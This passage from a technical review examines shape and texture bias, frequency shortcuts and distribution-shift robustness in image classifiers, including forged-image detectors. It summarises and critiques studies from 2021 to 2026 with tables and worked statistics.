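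The 14 people tested had a bandwidth of about one octave, which runs from about 20 to 40 cycles per image if centred on 28. The bands of the 76 networks were two to four times as wide, and a four-octave band with the same centre runs from 7 to 112. Noise that people hardly notice can therefore disrupt a network. The three properties of the curve explained 51% of the variation in shape bias and, among adversarially trained networks, 66% of the variation in adversarial robustness. But adversarial training widened the band, making it less like the human one.

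Gavrikov and Keuper changed the test because many networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. Without a correction, the curve fitted to the standard ResNet-50 had a meaningless bandwidth of 11,295 octaves. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy on noise-free low-contrast images and used all 50,000 validation images. With these changes, the ResNet-50's bandwidth was 5.67 octaves. The measurement is still coarse, since 13 of the 48 networks had a bandwidth of exactly 4.74 octaves.

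They compared each bias with average accuracy on four groups of tests:

- **In-distribution:** ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 and a relabelled version of ImageNet.
- **Robustness:** ImageNet-C, a set with ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-A.
- **Concepts:** ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet.
- **Adversarial:** an attack that moves no pixel by more than 0.5/255 of the brightness range.

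### Rank correlations

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two measures, and there are n models without ties, then

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 when the two orders agree and −1 when one reverses the other. Five of the 48 networks show how the result can depend on the test:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch |
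|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe "A3" | 0.13 | 77.6% | 41.0% | 24.6% |
| Recipe "V2" | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% |
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| **Rank correlation with shape bias** | | **−0.9** | **−0.1** | **0.6** |

On ImageNet, the squared rank differences are 9, 9, 0, 4 and 16, so r = 1 − 6 × 38/120 = −0.9.

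In the full collection too, in-distribution accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on the concept tests, where the original textures are missing, and none with accuracy on the other groups of tests. A low shape bias didn't guarantee high accuracy either. On ImageNet-A, the A3 network scored 6.4% and the V2 network 16.7%, although their shape biases were nearly the same.

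Adversarially trained networks followed a different trend. These four trained against Euclidean attacks of increasing size, with zero meaning no attack:

| Attack size in training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8% | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 70.4% | 39.0% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 62.8% | 37.0% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 56.1% | 33.1% | 53.6% |

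Accuracy on renditions and under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, and a rank correlation can't represent such a rise and fall. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the networks were getting worse at everything. The attack lowered the last network's accuracy only from 56.1% to 53.6%, so its low accuracy under attack mostly reflects its low accuracy without one.

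Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated only with adversarial robustness. High-frequency bias correlated positively with accuracy on every group except the adversarial one, where the correlation was negative. The positive correlations were surprising because people can barely see anything in the high-pass images. But the gains levelled off or reversed after a small amount of high-frequency bias, and even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of images from that band alone.

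Narrower critical bands correlated with better accuracy in distribution and on the robustness tests, while wider ones correlated with adversarial robustness. The centre frequency correlated with none of these. No bias predicted all four kinds of accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a better predictor than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other tests, excluding Stylized-ImageNet and the adversarial attack.

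### What a collection of models can establish

Keeping the architecture fixed rules out one confounder, but changing the training method still changes many things at once. Thirteen of the 15 networks in the adversarial series had a high-frequency bias that rounds to zero, and no other network did. Those thirteen include the networks with the lowest ImageNet accuracy. Some of the positive correlation could therefore arise because adversarial training lowers both this bias and accuracy, even if high frequencies contribute nothing to accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper also warn that their adversarially trained networks are unusually alike, since they differ only in the attack used to train them.

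A missing or negative correlation doesn't prove that a feature is useless, because in-distribution accuracy can mask its effect. Suppose, for example, that shape bias has a correlation of −0.7 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.3 with accuracy under some shift, and that the two accuracies correlate at 0.79. The correlation between shape bias and shifted accuracy, after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, is then

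(−0.3 + 0.7 × 0.79) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.79²)) = 0.58.

Shape bias would correlate with lower accuracy under the shift across all models, but with higher accuracy among models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The study correlated raw accuracies, so it doesn't show whether shape bias predicts effective robustness.

Errors in measuring a bias can also weaken its correlations. Kim and colleagues point out that the texture cue in conflict images often contains shape information. This observation contributed to a later dispute over the test.

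Individual counterexamples are more conclusive, at least against the claim that shape bias determines robustness. Three of the 48 networks had almost the same shape bias, between 0.51 and 0.54, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C were 59.5% with DeepAugment and AugMix, 44.4% with noise training and 37.5% with adversarial training.

### Animals, artifacts and blur

Averages over classes and corruptions hide cases where texture is the better cue. Qiu, Kan and colleagues looked for them in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2024), using 64 animal and 64 artifact classes from ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50s on images reduced to shape, such as edge maps, or reduced to texture by shuffling patches. Each network's test images had the same treatment:

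| Test images | Shape only | Texture only |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 68% | 75% |
| Artifacts | 72% | 64% |
| Animals, corrupted | 24% | 26% |
| Artifacts, corrupted | 33% | 20% |

Texture was a better cue than shape for recognising animals, even in corrupted images. Texture will therefore look more useful on a benchmark with many animals than on one full of furniture and tools.

The team then trained two networks on full photographs, replacing about half with shape images for one network and with texture images for the other. The shape-biased network averaged 45.6% accuracy across 15 corruptions, compared with 41.3% for the texture-biased network, and did much better on noise and frost. The texture-biased network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the outlines of objects. On zoom blur, it scored 50.8%, compared with 44.2% for the shape-biased network.

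Qiu and colleagues explain that blur and warping damage shape more than texture. They also acknowledge that the corrupted images may look more like the images the texture-biased network trained on. In their second experiment, training with colour changes, which should encourage the use of shape, gave 68.9% accuracy on images with altered contrast, while training with shifts and rotations gave 45.1%. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because some of the colour changes also altered contrast.

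### Training on combined cues

If the better cue depends on the image, a network that can use both should do better than one limited to either. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) tested this with networks that saw only edges and BagNets that saw only small patches. On STL-10, with 100 labelled images per class, the two kinds of network made quite different mistakes. Whether one was right on an image had a correlation of 0.21 with whether the other was, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Combining the predictions of an edge network and a BagNet gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for two edge networks and 53.4% for two BagNets.

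They got larger gains from co-training, in which each network labels the unlabelled images it is most confident about and both then train on the pooled labels. On CIFAR-10, an edge network and a BagNet started at 51.9% and 42.2% accuracy. A new standard network trained on their final labels reached 74.3%, compared with 65.1% when two standard networks had supplied the labels. Shape and texture therefore both contribute to in-distribution accuracy, at least when labels are scarce.

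Co-training also reduced reliance on a spurious feature. Jain and colleagues tinted the labelled STL-10 images with a different colour for each class but left the test images untinted. A BagNet classified 13.1% of the test images correctly, little better than guessing, while an edge network got 56.0% because edge detection removes most of the colour. Co-training with the edge network raised the BagNet to 55.3%. Averaging the two networks' predictions didn't help. The method needs unlabelled images in which the spurious correlation is absent, and one cue that doesn't easily capture that correlation.

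Qiu and colleagues designed a network to adjust how much it relies on shape and texture for each image. One output layer favours shape, one favours texture, one is trained on both, and a fourth sets the weight of the other three. On blurred images, the fourth layer gave the texture layer the most weight, as intended. Corruption error was 57.4, compared with 79.2 for an ordinary network and 60.7 for a version with three identical output layers, so specialising the layers accounts for only a small part of the gain. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 84.3% to 85.5%.

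### Removing one cue at a time

Shape bias records which cue wins when two conflict, but a robust network may need to manage with whichever cue is left. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, measured this by making two versions of each photograph. For the shape version, they smoothed colours within regions but not across edges. For the texture version, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same photograph. If Q_O, Q_S and Q_T are a network's accuracies on the original, shape and texture versions, its robustness score is

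R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2·Q_O).

They tested 43 classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models, on contrast changes, noise, frequency filtering and scrambled Fourier phases. Three of them show how R differs from shape bias. The last column is the average share of accuracy that remained after the corruptions:

| Model | Q_S | Q_T | R | Shape bias | Accuracy kept |
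|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 L | 0.921 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.542 | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt L | 0.838 | 0.969 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.784 |
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 0.799 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.564 | 0.696 |

CLIP had the highest shape bias of the three and kept the least accuracy. Across all 43 classifiers, the rank correlation with accuracy kept was 0.951 for R, 0.793 for the usual shape bias, and 0.887 for accuracy on the shape version alone. Most of R's advantage over shape bias therefore comes from measuring how well a network recognises shapes, rather than how often it prefers them to textures.

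R is more useful as a predictor than as an explanation. Smoothing a photograph or cutting it up is a kind of corruption, so R partly predicts robustness to some corruptions from robustness to others. The classifiers also differ in architecture and training data, which Gavrikov and Keuper had controlled.

The advantage disappeared for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Heinert and colleagues tested 23 segmentation networks on street scenes and on a broader set of indoor and outdoor photographs. With 32 cells, R correlated with robustness at about 0.47 on both datasets, while performance on the shape version alone correlated at 0.76 and 0.85. Being able to use texture without shape seems to matter less when the task is to find object boundaries.

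## Narrow frequency patterns that help on one test and hurt on another, 2022 to 2026

A network may need only a small part of an object's shape or texture to recognise its class. The spacing of a zebra's stripes might be enough, for example. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, searched for these shortcuts by removing frequencies from the images that a network classifies. People can spot some other shortcuts, such as a caption or a coloured patch, by looking through the training images, but they would probably miss frequency shortcuts.

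### Removing one frequency at a time

The results of the 2022 search depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), therefore tested each frequency separately:

1. Take a trained network and the test images of one class.
2. Remove a single frequency from all of these images and record how much the network's loss rises. Put it back and repeat for every other frequency.
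3. Keep the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most.
4. Filter the test images of every class so that only those frequencies remain, and count how many the network assigns to the chosen class.

The true-positive rate is the share of images from the class that the network labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of images from other classes that it wrongly gives the same label. The team diagnosed a shortcut when both rates were high, because the frequencies then trigger the label even in images from other classes.

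Several networks were trained on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. AugMix, in the table, is a data augmentation method that blends several altered copies of each photograph.

| Network | Class | True positives, full images | True positives, 5% of frequencies | False positives, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
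| ResNet-18 | Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | Container ship | 92% | 88% | 24% |
| ResNet-18, stylised images | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18, stylised images | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |

Training on stylised images removed the zebra shortcut but created a shortcut for Siamese cats that the team describes as based on shape. A network trained to use shape may therefore still use only part of it. The frequencies the team selected for this network also worked on a transformer, which recognised 82% of the filtered images of Siamese cats and 92% of those of container ships. This suggests that shortcuts come largely from the data.

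A high false-positive rate may also arise because the network has a default answer for unfamiliar images, since it has to choose one of the ten classes even when an image has lost 95% of its frequencies. If that answer is "container ship", the true-positive and false-positive rates for that class will both be high although the network has recognised nothing. A result in the supplement to *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* fits this explanation. With only 1% of the frequencies, the AugMix network assigned 94% of container ships to the right class, more than it did with 5%, but it also gave that label to 64% of all other images. The zebra result is more convincing, because the ordinary ResNet-18 assigned 80% of zebras and only 12% of other images to the zebra class.

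### Which frequencies a network learns first

Earlier theory, mostly about networks that predict numbers rather than classes, suggests that networks learn low frequencies first. Shunxin Wang and colleagues tested this for classification on four artificial datasets, each with four classes of small patterns. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from only one band, which varied across the datasets from the lowest quarter of the spectrum to the highest. ResNet-18 always learned this class first, even when its band was the highest. Networks seem to start with whatever separates the classes most easily, which in photographs is often the coarse layout.

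Another class contained frequencies from all four bands. When the team removed two of these bands from the test images, the network's accuracy on this class changed by only one point in two of the datasets but fell by 9 and 18 points in the other two.

Photographs of zebras have more energy at middle and high frequencies than the other ImageNet-10 classes, while photographs of hummingbirds have less energy at almost every frequency. Networks learned these two classes faster than the rest. In one test, a network classified a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence. It classified a photograph of a horse as an ox, a reasonable choice since none of the ten classes was "horse", and gave "zebra" a probability of 2.11%. When the team blended the two photographs, with 40% of the weight on the clothes and 60% on the horse, the network gave "zebra" a probability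 of 97.26%.

### Does the shortcut survive the shift?

To test shortcuts under a distribution shift, the team collected ImageNet-SCT, which has ten classes of 70 images in seven styles, including cartoons, sculptures and sketches. Each class corresponds to a different but related class in ImageNet-10, such as fishing vessels to container ships and horses to zebras. ResNet-18 averaged 36.7% accuracy on these images, compared with 92.0% on the original photographs. It classified 42.9% of the fishing vessels as container ships but only 2.9% of the horses as zebras.

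Wang and colleagues concluded that a shortcut impairs generalisation when the new images lack its pattern, and creates an illusion of generalisation when they still contain it. The result for fishing vessels fits this, since five of the six networks did better on them than on the average class. The result for horses is weak evidence, because a network that had learned both the outline and the stripes of zebras might also not classify a horse as a zebra.

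The results for tabby cats, which resemble Siamese cats in shape, don't support the conclusion either. Wang and colleagues report that these results were above average, but five of the six networks were less accurate on tabby cats than on the average class. The sixth, which had trained on stylised images and had the Siamese cat shortcut, was about average.

### A search through ImageNet

Testing frequencies one by one is practical for ten classes but very slow for a thousand. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 25,000 distinct frequencies, so removing each in turn from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would require 1.25 billion predictions for every network. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, introduced a faster, hierarchical search that starts with large pieces of the spectrum:

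1. Divide the spectrum into patches and sample some of them.
2. Filter the images of one class to those patches and measure the network's loss on that class.
3. Keep the patches that give the lowest loss, 60% of the total.
4. Divide these into smaller patches and repeat until about 5% of the frequencies are left.
5. Test the network on images of the class that contain only these frequencies. If the true-positive rate is above a set threshold, the class has a shortcut.

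If every stage keeps 60% of what remains, six stages leave 4.7% of the spectrum.

Besides being faster, this search can find shortcuts that the 2023 method would miss. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing either one does little damage while the other is present, so the older method ranks both low. The newer search measures how well the network does with most of the spectrum gone, and either frequency may then be enough. But it can still miss a shortcut if the necessary frequencies are in different patches and one of these patches drops out early, so a class without a detected shortcut may still have one.

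The search found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 and images with common corruptions. This advantage disappeared or reversed on sketches and other renditions. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which new photographs and many corrupted ones keep but drawings often leave out.

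The same feature can therefore help a network generalise, help it withstand some shifts and harm it under others. An average over robustness tests can hide this. Wang and colleagues compared two models, ResNet-50 and CCT (a small transformer that begins with convolutional layers), both with about 80% accuracy on ImageNet. The model with more shortcuts was more accurate on common corruptions, 57.73% against 48.85%. Someone who tested only corruptions would choose it as the more robust model, but it might perform poorly on drawings.

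These comparisons don't prove that shortcuts cause the differences, because the two models also differ in architecture. A class with a distinctive texture may also be easy to recognise in photographs and hard to recognise in drawings, regardless of how many frequencies the network uses. To separate these explanations, one would have to prevent a network from learning a particular shortcut and measure its accuracy again.

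Some training methods aim to stop a network from relying on a narrow set of frequencies. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, filter some training images so that they contain only the frequencies that matter most for other classes. A frequency pattern then no longer identifies a single class, so the network has to use a broader range of frequencies. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) keeps changing the frequency statistics of the training data so that no narrow set stays dominant.

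"Window screen" is the strangest class in the 2025 results. One network recognised 66% of the full photographs, but 94% after a filter removed about 95% of their frequencies. Photographs of window screens usually show other things too, such as a garden behind the mesh, and the filter may remove these distractions.

The filter may also make every photograph look like a window screen, because an image rebuilt from a few isolated frequencies consists of regular, overlapping waves that resemble a mesh. The true-positive rate can't rule this out, since it counts only images that show window screens. The 2023 definition, which also includes false positives, is better suited to detecting this problem, though it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a default answer.

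### Low frequencies that reduce accuracy

In some applications, the label depends on a surface's texture rather than an object's outline. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 14 kinds of colorectal tissue, 27 kinds of fabric and 40 kinds of ground, along with real and AI-generated images. The networks relied mainly on a few low frequencies, although one would expect them to use fine detail for these tasks.

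The team used the discrete cosine transform, which arranges the frequency components of an image in a grid with the lowest frequency at the top left. They grouped the components by diagonal, so that each group contained similar frequencies. To measure how much a trained network relied on each diagonal, they removed one diagonal at a time from the validation images. To find out how well a network could do without the low frequencies, they trained a new one with the lowest diagonals removed from both the training and test images.

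The lowest frequency alone contributed 28% of the network's accuracy on ground and 24% on tissue. Yet networks trained without it were more accurate. The next table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on new images of ground, averaged over six training settings for each of two versions of gradient descent, SGD and Adam:

| Lowest diagonals removed | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% |
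| 2 | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 75.3% |

Removing one diagonal produced most of the gain. That diagonal has a single component in each colour channel, proportional to the channel's average over the whole image, so removing it subtracts the image's average brightness and colour. In images of ground, the main problem seems to be that the network relied too much on average colour, which for a patch of gravel depends on the light as well as on the gravel. This would be a simpler shortcut than the broad blobs and background cues that Şirin and colleagues describe.

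The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 10% in distribution and up to 40% under shift. The 10% is almost certainly in percentage points, because the largest gain on ground with SGD was 7.7 points, a relative increase of 11%, which would exceed the abstract's maximum. On tissue, accuracy rose 4 points, from 84% to 88%. The paper reports gains under shift in the same way, so the 40% is probably in points too.

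Removing low frequencies raised in-distribution accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of four architectures and three image sets (tissue, fabric and ground). The exceptions were two transformers trained on fabric. The fabric photographs show people wearing the clothes, so they contain body shapes and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the label. Removing just one diagonal stopped ResNet-50 from depending mainly on the lowest frequencies, but the transformers still did.

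Transformers' accuracy could also be erratic on ground. In one of the six settings for a small transformer, it fell from 59.7% to 34.7% with three diagonals removed, then rose to 62.5% with seven removed. The averages for ResNet-50 are much steadier.

### A feature that harms both abilities

Most of the features discussed so far help a network classify new images from the training distribution, even if they fail under a shift. A zebra's stripes identify zebras in photographs, and the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described predict the labels of new images. In these texture tasks, however, networks that can't use the low frequencies do better in distribution and often under shift too.

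A network trained on complete images could in principle ignore the low frequencies and do just as well. Şirin and colleagues attribute its failure to do so to gradient starvation and the bias towards easy features. They also cite work by Chiang and others suggesting that gradient descent isn't the only cause. In an artificial problem, simple solutions occupied about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as complex ones, so other training methods would also tend to find them.

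The results were different for objects. On CIFAR-10, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and accuracy fell sharply after six diagonals had been removed. The coarse shapes of planes and ships are useful, and the network relied on a wide range of low frequencies rather than the first few. The results for satellite images and galaxies fell in between. Networks depended heavily on the lowest frequencies for both, and removing them lowered accuracy by about one point in distribution but raised it by 3 to 7 points on average over three corruptions.

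The largest gains under shift were on fog, which mostly changes low frequencies. On Gaussian blur and elastic distortion, accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether the better features outweighed the damage to higher frequencies. Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter had produced a similar trade-off on ImageNet.

The fog results exaggerate how much better the network's features had become. In these tests, the team added fog to the images and then removed the low frequencies, which also removed much of the fog. Accuracy would probably have risen even if the network had learned nothing new. In another version, they removed the low frequencies both before and after adding fog, but the second filter still removed some of the fog.

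NICO++ provides a more natural test, with photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as on grass, on rock, in water or in dim light. Networks trained on some settings were tested on another. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by up to 8 points, probably because it made the networks rely less on the background. Since NICO++ tests object recognition, this result shows that low-frequency cues can also cause problems outside texture tasks when the background changes. But some of the gain may come from the filter subtracting average brightness, which makes dim photographs look more like bright ones.

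### Do large pretrained models have the problem?

Şirin and colleagues also tested foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for reuse in many tasks. They froze each network and trained one new layer on its features. On ground, removing low frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy (86 million weights) by up to 1.5 points in distribution and 4 points under shift. DINOv3's accuracy (840 million weights) was stable at first, then declined. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply from the start.

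Şirin and colleagues interpret CLIP's fall as a sign that it depends strongly on low frequencies, and suggest that captions encourage this because they describe objects in broad terms. The comparison with ResNet-50 is not quite fair to CLIP, because ResNet-50 had trained on filtered images from the beginning. The frozen part of each foundation model had not, so filtered images were a distribution shift for them. The fall shows that CLIP relies on low frequencies, but not that a version of CLIP trained without them would do worse.

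On tissue, ResNet-50 did surprisingly well against much larger models made for medical images:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy on tissue |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH, trained on images and text | 307 million | 82% |
| ResNet-50, all frequencies | 25 million | 84% |
| ResNet-50, low frequencies removed | 25 million | 88% |
| Hibou-L, trained on images | 300 million | 90% |

When the team shrank the photographs of ground from 224 pixels across to 112 and then 56, the contribution of the lowest frequency rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, so the network has less to use instead of the average colour. Results from 32-pixel datasets such as CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for larger images.

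### Two definitions of a shortcut

Wang et al. and Şirin et al. both use the word "shortcut", but they test for different things. In their 2025 search, Wang et al. call a set of frequencies a shortcut if it is sufficient for a trained network to recognise one class. Such a set may be a good cue on ordinary photographs. Şirin et al. call low frequencies a shortcut if they dominate a network's decisions even though higher frequencies predict the label better. Their evidence is that accuracy rises when the network trains without the low frequencies.

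| | Wang and colleagues (2025) | Şirin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One class | A whole dataset |
| Frequencies | Any small set | The lowest few |
| Main test | Keep only these frequencies in the test images | Remove them, then train again |
| Sign of a shortcut | The network still recognises the class | In-distribution accuracy rises |

Zebra stripes could easily meet only the 2025 definition, because removing them is unlikely to help a network recognise zebras. Average colour could meet the other definition but not the 2025 one, because it can mislead a network about the ground without being enough on its own to identify any kind of ground.

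Strong reliance on a frequency doesn't establish that it is a shortcut under either definition. Networks depended heavily on the lowest frequency in satellite images, but Şirin and colleagues don't call it a shortcut there, because removing it slightly lowered accuracy. A network can also rely on a set of frequencies that is useful only in combination with others, like the transplanted fine detail in *Natural Jammers*.

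The difference also affects whether to remove a shortcut. Removing one that meets Şirin's definition does not reduce in-distribution accuracy, but removing one that meets only the 2025 definition may improve results on drawings while lowering accuracy on photographs and corrupted images.

### Detecting forged images

Programs that detect AI-generated images have the same difficulty with changes of source, because new image generators keep appearing. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four networks to tell real faces from faces generated by ProGAN. They tested the networks on unaltered ProGAN faces, on ProGAN faces altered by compression, noise or an adversarial attack, and on faces from another generator, StyleGAN. The generated images differed from real ones mainly at high frequencies, and each generator left its own pattern.

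The detectors were very accurate on ProGAN but poor on StyleGAN and on the altered images. When the team trained and tested them on low-pass images, which lack high frequencies, accuracy on ProGAN fell. Two of the four networks, ResNet-18 and Xception, became considerably more accurate on StyleGAN and the altered images. High frequencies had therefore helped these two detectors with familiar forgeries but hurt their accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

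Liu and colleagues also tested a small detector after each pass through the training data. Its accuracy on unfamiliar forgeries improved for about six passes and then declined. They attribute this to networks' tendency to learn high frequencies later, but they didn't measure which frequencies the detector used at each stage. Other kinds of overfitting to ProGAN could have produced the same decline.

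Şirin and colleagues got the opposite result with different generators. They trained ResNet-50 to detect Midjourney images and tested it on images from another generator, GLIDE. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 25 points. They call this in-distribution accuracy, but a change of generator is a distribution shift in the sense used here. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), which compared detectors on 25 test sets, also found that frequency features can improve generalisation to unseen generators. The unreliable cue depends on how the real and fake training images happen to differ, so there is no frequency band that detectors should always ignore.

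Some frequency differences between real and AI-generated images have nothing to do with what the images show. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) passed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and tested a frequency-based detector on the results. The rebuilt images looked identical to the originals, but the detector flagged 93% of them as fake. The paper proposes training on fake images whose frequencies and pixels closely match those of real ones, so that a detector can't rely on accidental differences.

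File compression can have a similar effect. *BIAS-ID* (2026) trained detectors on data in which JPEG compression was associated with either real or fake images. As compression increased, one detector shifted its predictions towards "real" and another towards "fake". Standard robustness tests can miss this because they compress real and fake images equally and report only how much accuracy falls. To reveal the bias, a test has to compress the two classes by different amounts and check the detector's scores as well as its accuracy.

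## The dispute over how to measure reliance on texture, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture still rested largely on images like the cat with elephant skin, whose shape and texture suggest different classes. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Burgert and colleagues argued that such images measure preference (which cue a network follows when the two conflict), and that researchers had mistaken this for reliance (how much the network needs each cue to classify an ordinary image).

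The two can differ, as they did for the invented classifier with three cues. Reliance is also more relevant to most distribution shifts. Blur weakens the texture of a cat's fur and a line drawing removes it, but neither replaces it with elephant skin.

### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues first objected that the texture cue contains more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline, so a boat rendered in the style of chairs contains recognisable parts of chairs. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to those small shapes.

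They also objected that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers a larger area than the shape. Two earlier experiments support this. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background of the conflict images with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background in a similar way, and shape bias rose in every model they tested.

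The last objection is that the human participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with different icons, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

A later study suggests that people chose shape so often partly because they didn't recognise many of the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

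### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue and measured the share of accuracy that remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
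- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but mostly preserves outlines.
- **Colour:** convert the image to grey.

Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. No one saw two versions of the same photograph, so about four people judged each version. Participants chose from an alphabetical list of category names or clicked "not clear". A network counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

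The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
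| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 architecture kept when local shape was removed. CLIP came closest to people in the first three columns, and nearly matched them when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages this similarity, but CLIP was also trained on far more images than most of the other networks.

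The conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on the second column. With standard training, removing texture lowered the network's accuracy slightly more than removing global shape did. If the 6 × 6 shuffle damaged something besides local shape, the case against texture bias would be much weaker.

### What shuffling does to an image

Shuffling adds straight edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by copying them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy on photographs with the added edges and 6.9% on shuffled ones. The edges alone therefore caused about half of the loss from shuffling. They caused about two thirds of it for the ResNet-50 with modern training, but only about a seventh for ConvNeXtV2.

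Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines don't explain everything, and the lines also interrupt some contours. But much of the measured "reliance on local shape" in ResNet-50 may be sensitivity to unfamiliar edges.

Training may have made some networks less sensitive to the edges that Burgert and colleagues' alterations add to images. CutMix, a common augmentation, creates similar edges by pasting a rectangle from one training photograph into another. Four of the eight convolutional networks were trained with CutMix, according to the paper's listed settings. These kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy without local shape, while the other four kept 22% to 42%. The networks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that CutMix was the cause. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation resembling their alterations could affect the results.

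Shuffling can also disrupt texture. A BagNet that reads patches 33 pixels wide can't use global shape, yet only about 2% of such patches would fit inside a single 37-pixel piece. The rest would cross a boundary between pieces and mix unrelated parts of the photograph. A network that recognised objects from patches of fur could therefore fail this test as well.

The team's checks would have missed this damage. They measured texture by local contrast and high-frequency energy, and shuffled images got the maximum score of 1.00 on both. Both measures mainly reflect fine detail, and their formulas cap each score at 1, so the scores can't show the extra detail that the new edges add.

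### Comparing equal amounts of damage

A larger problem is that a shuffle and a filter may remove very different amounts of useful information. By the team's own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. A network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

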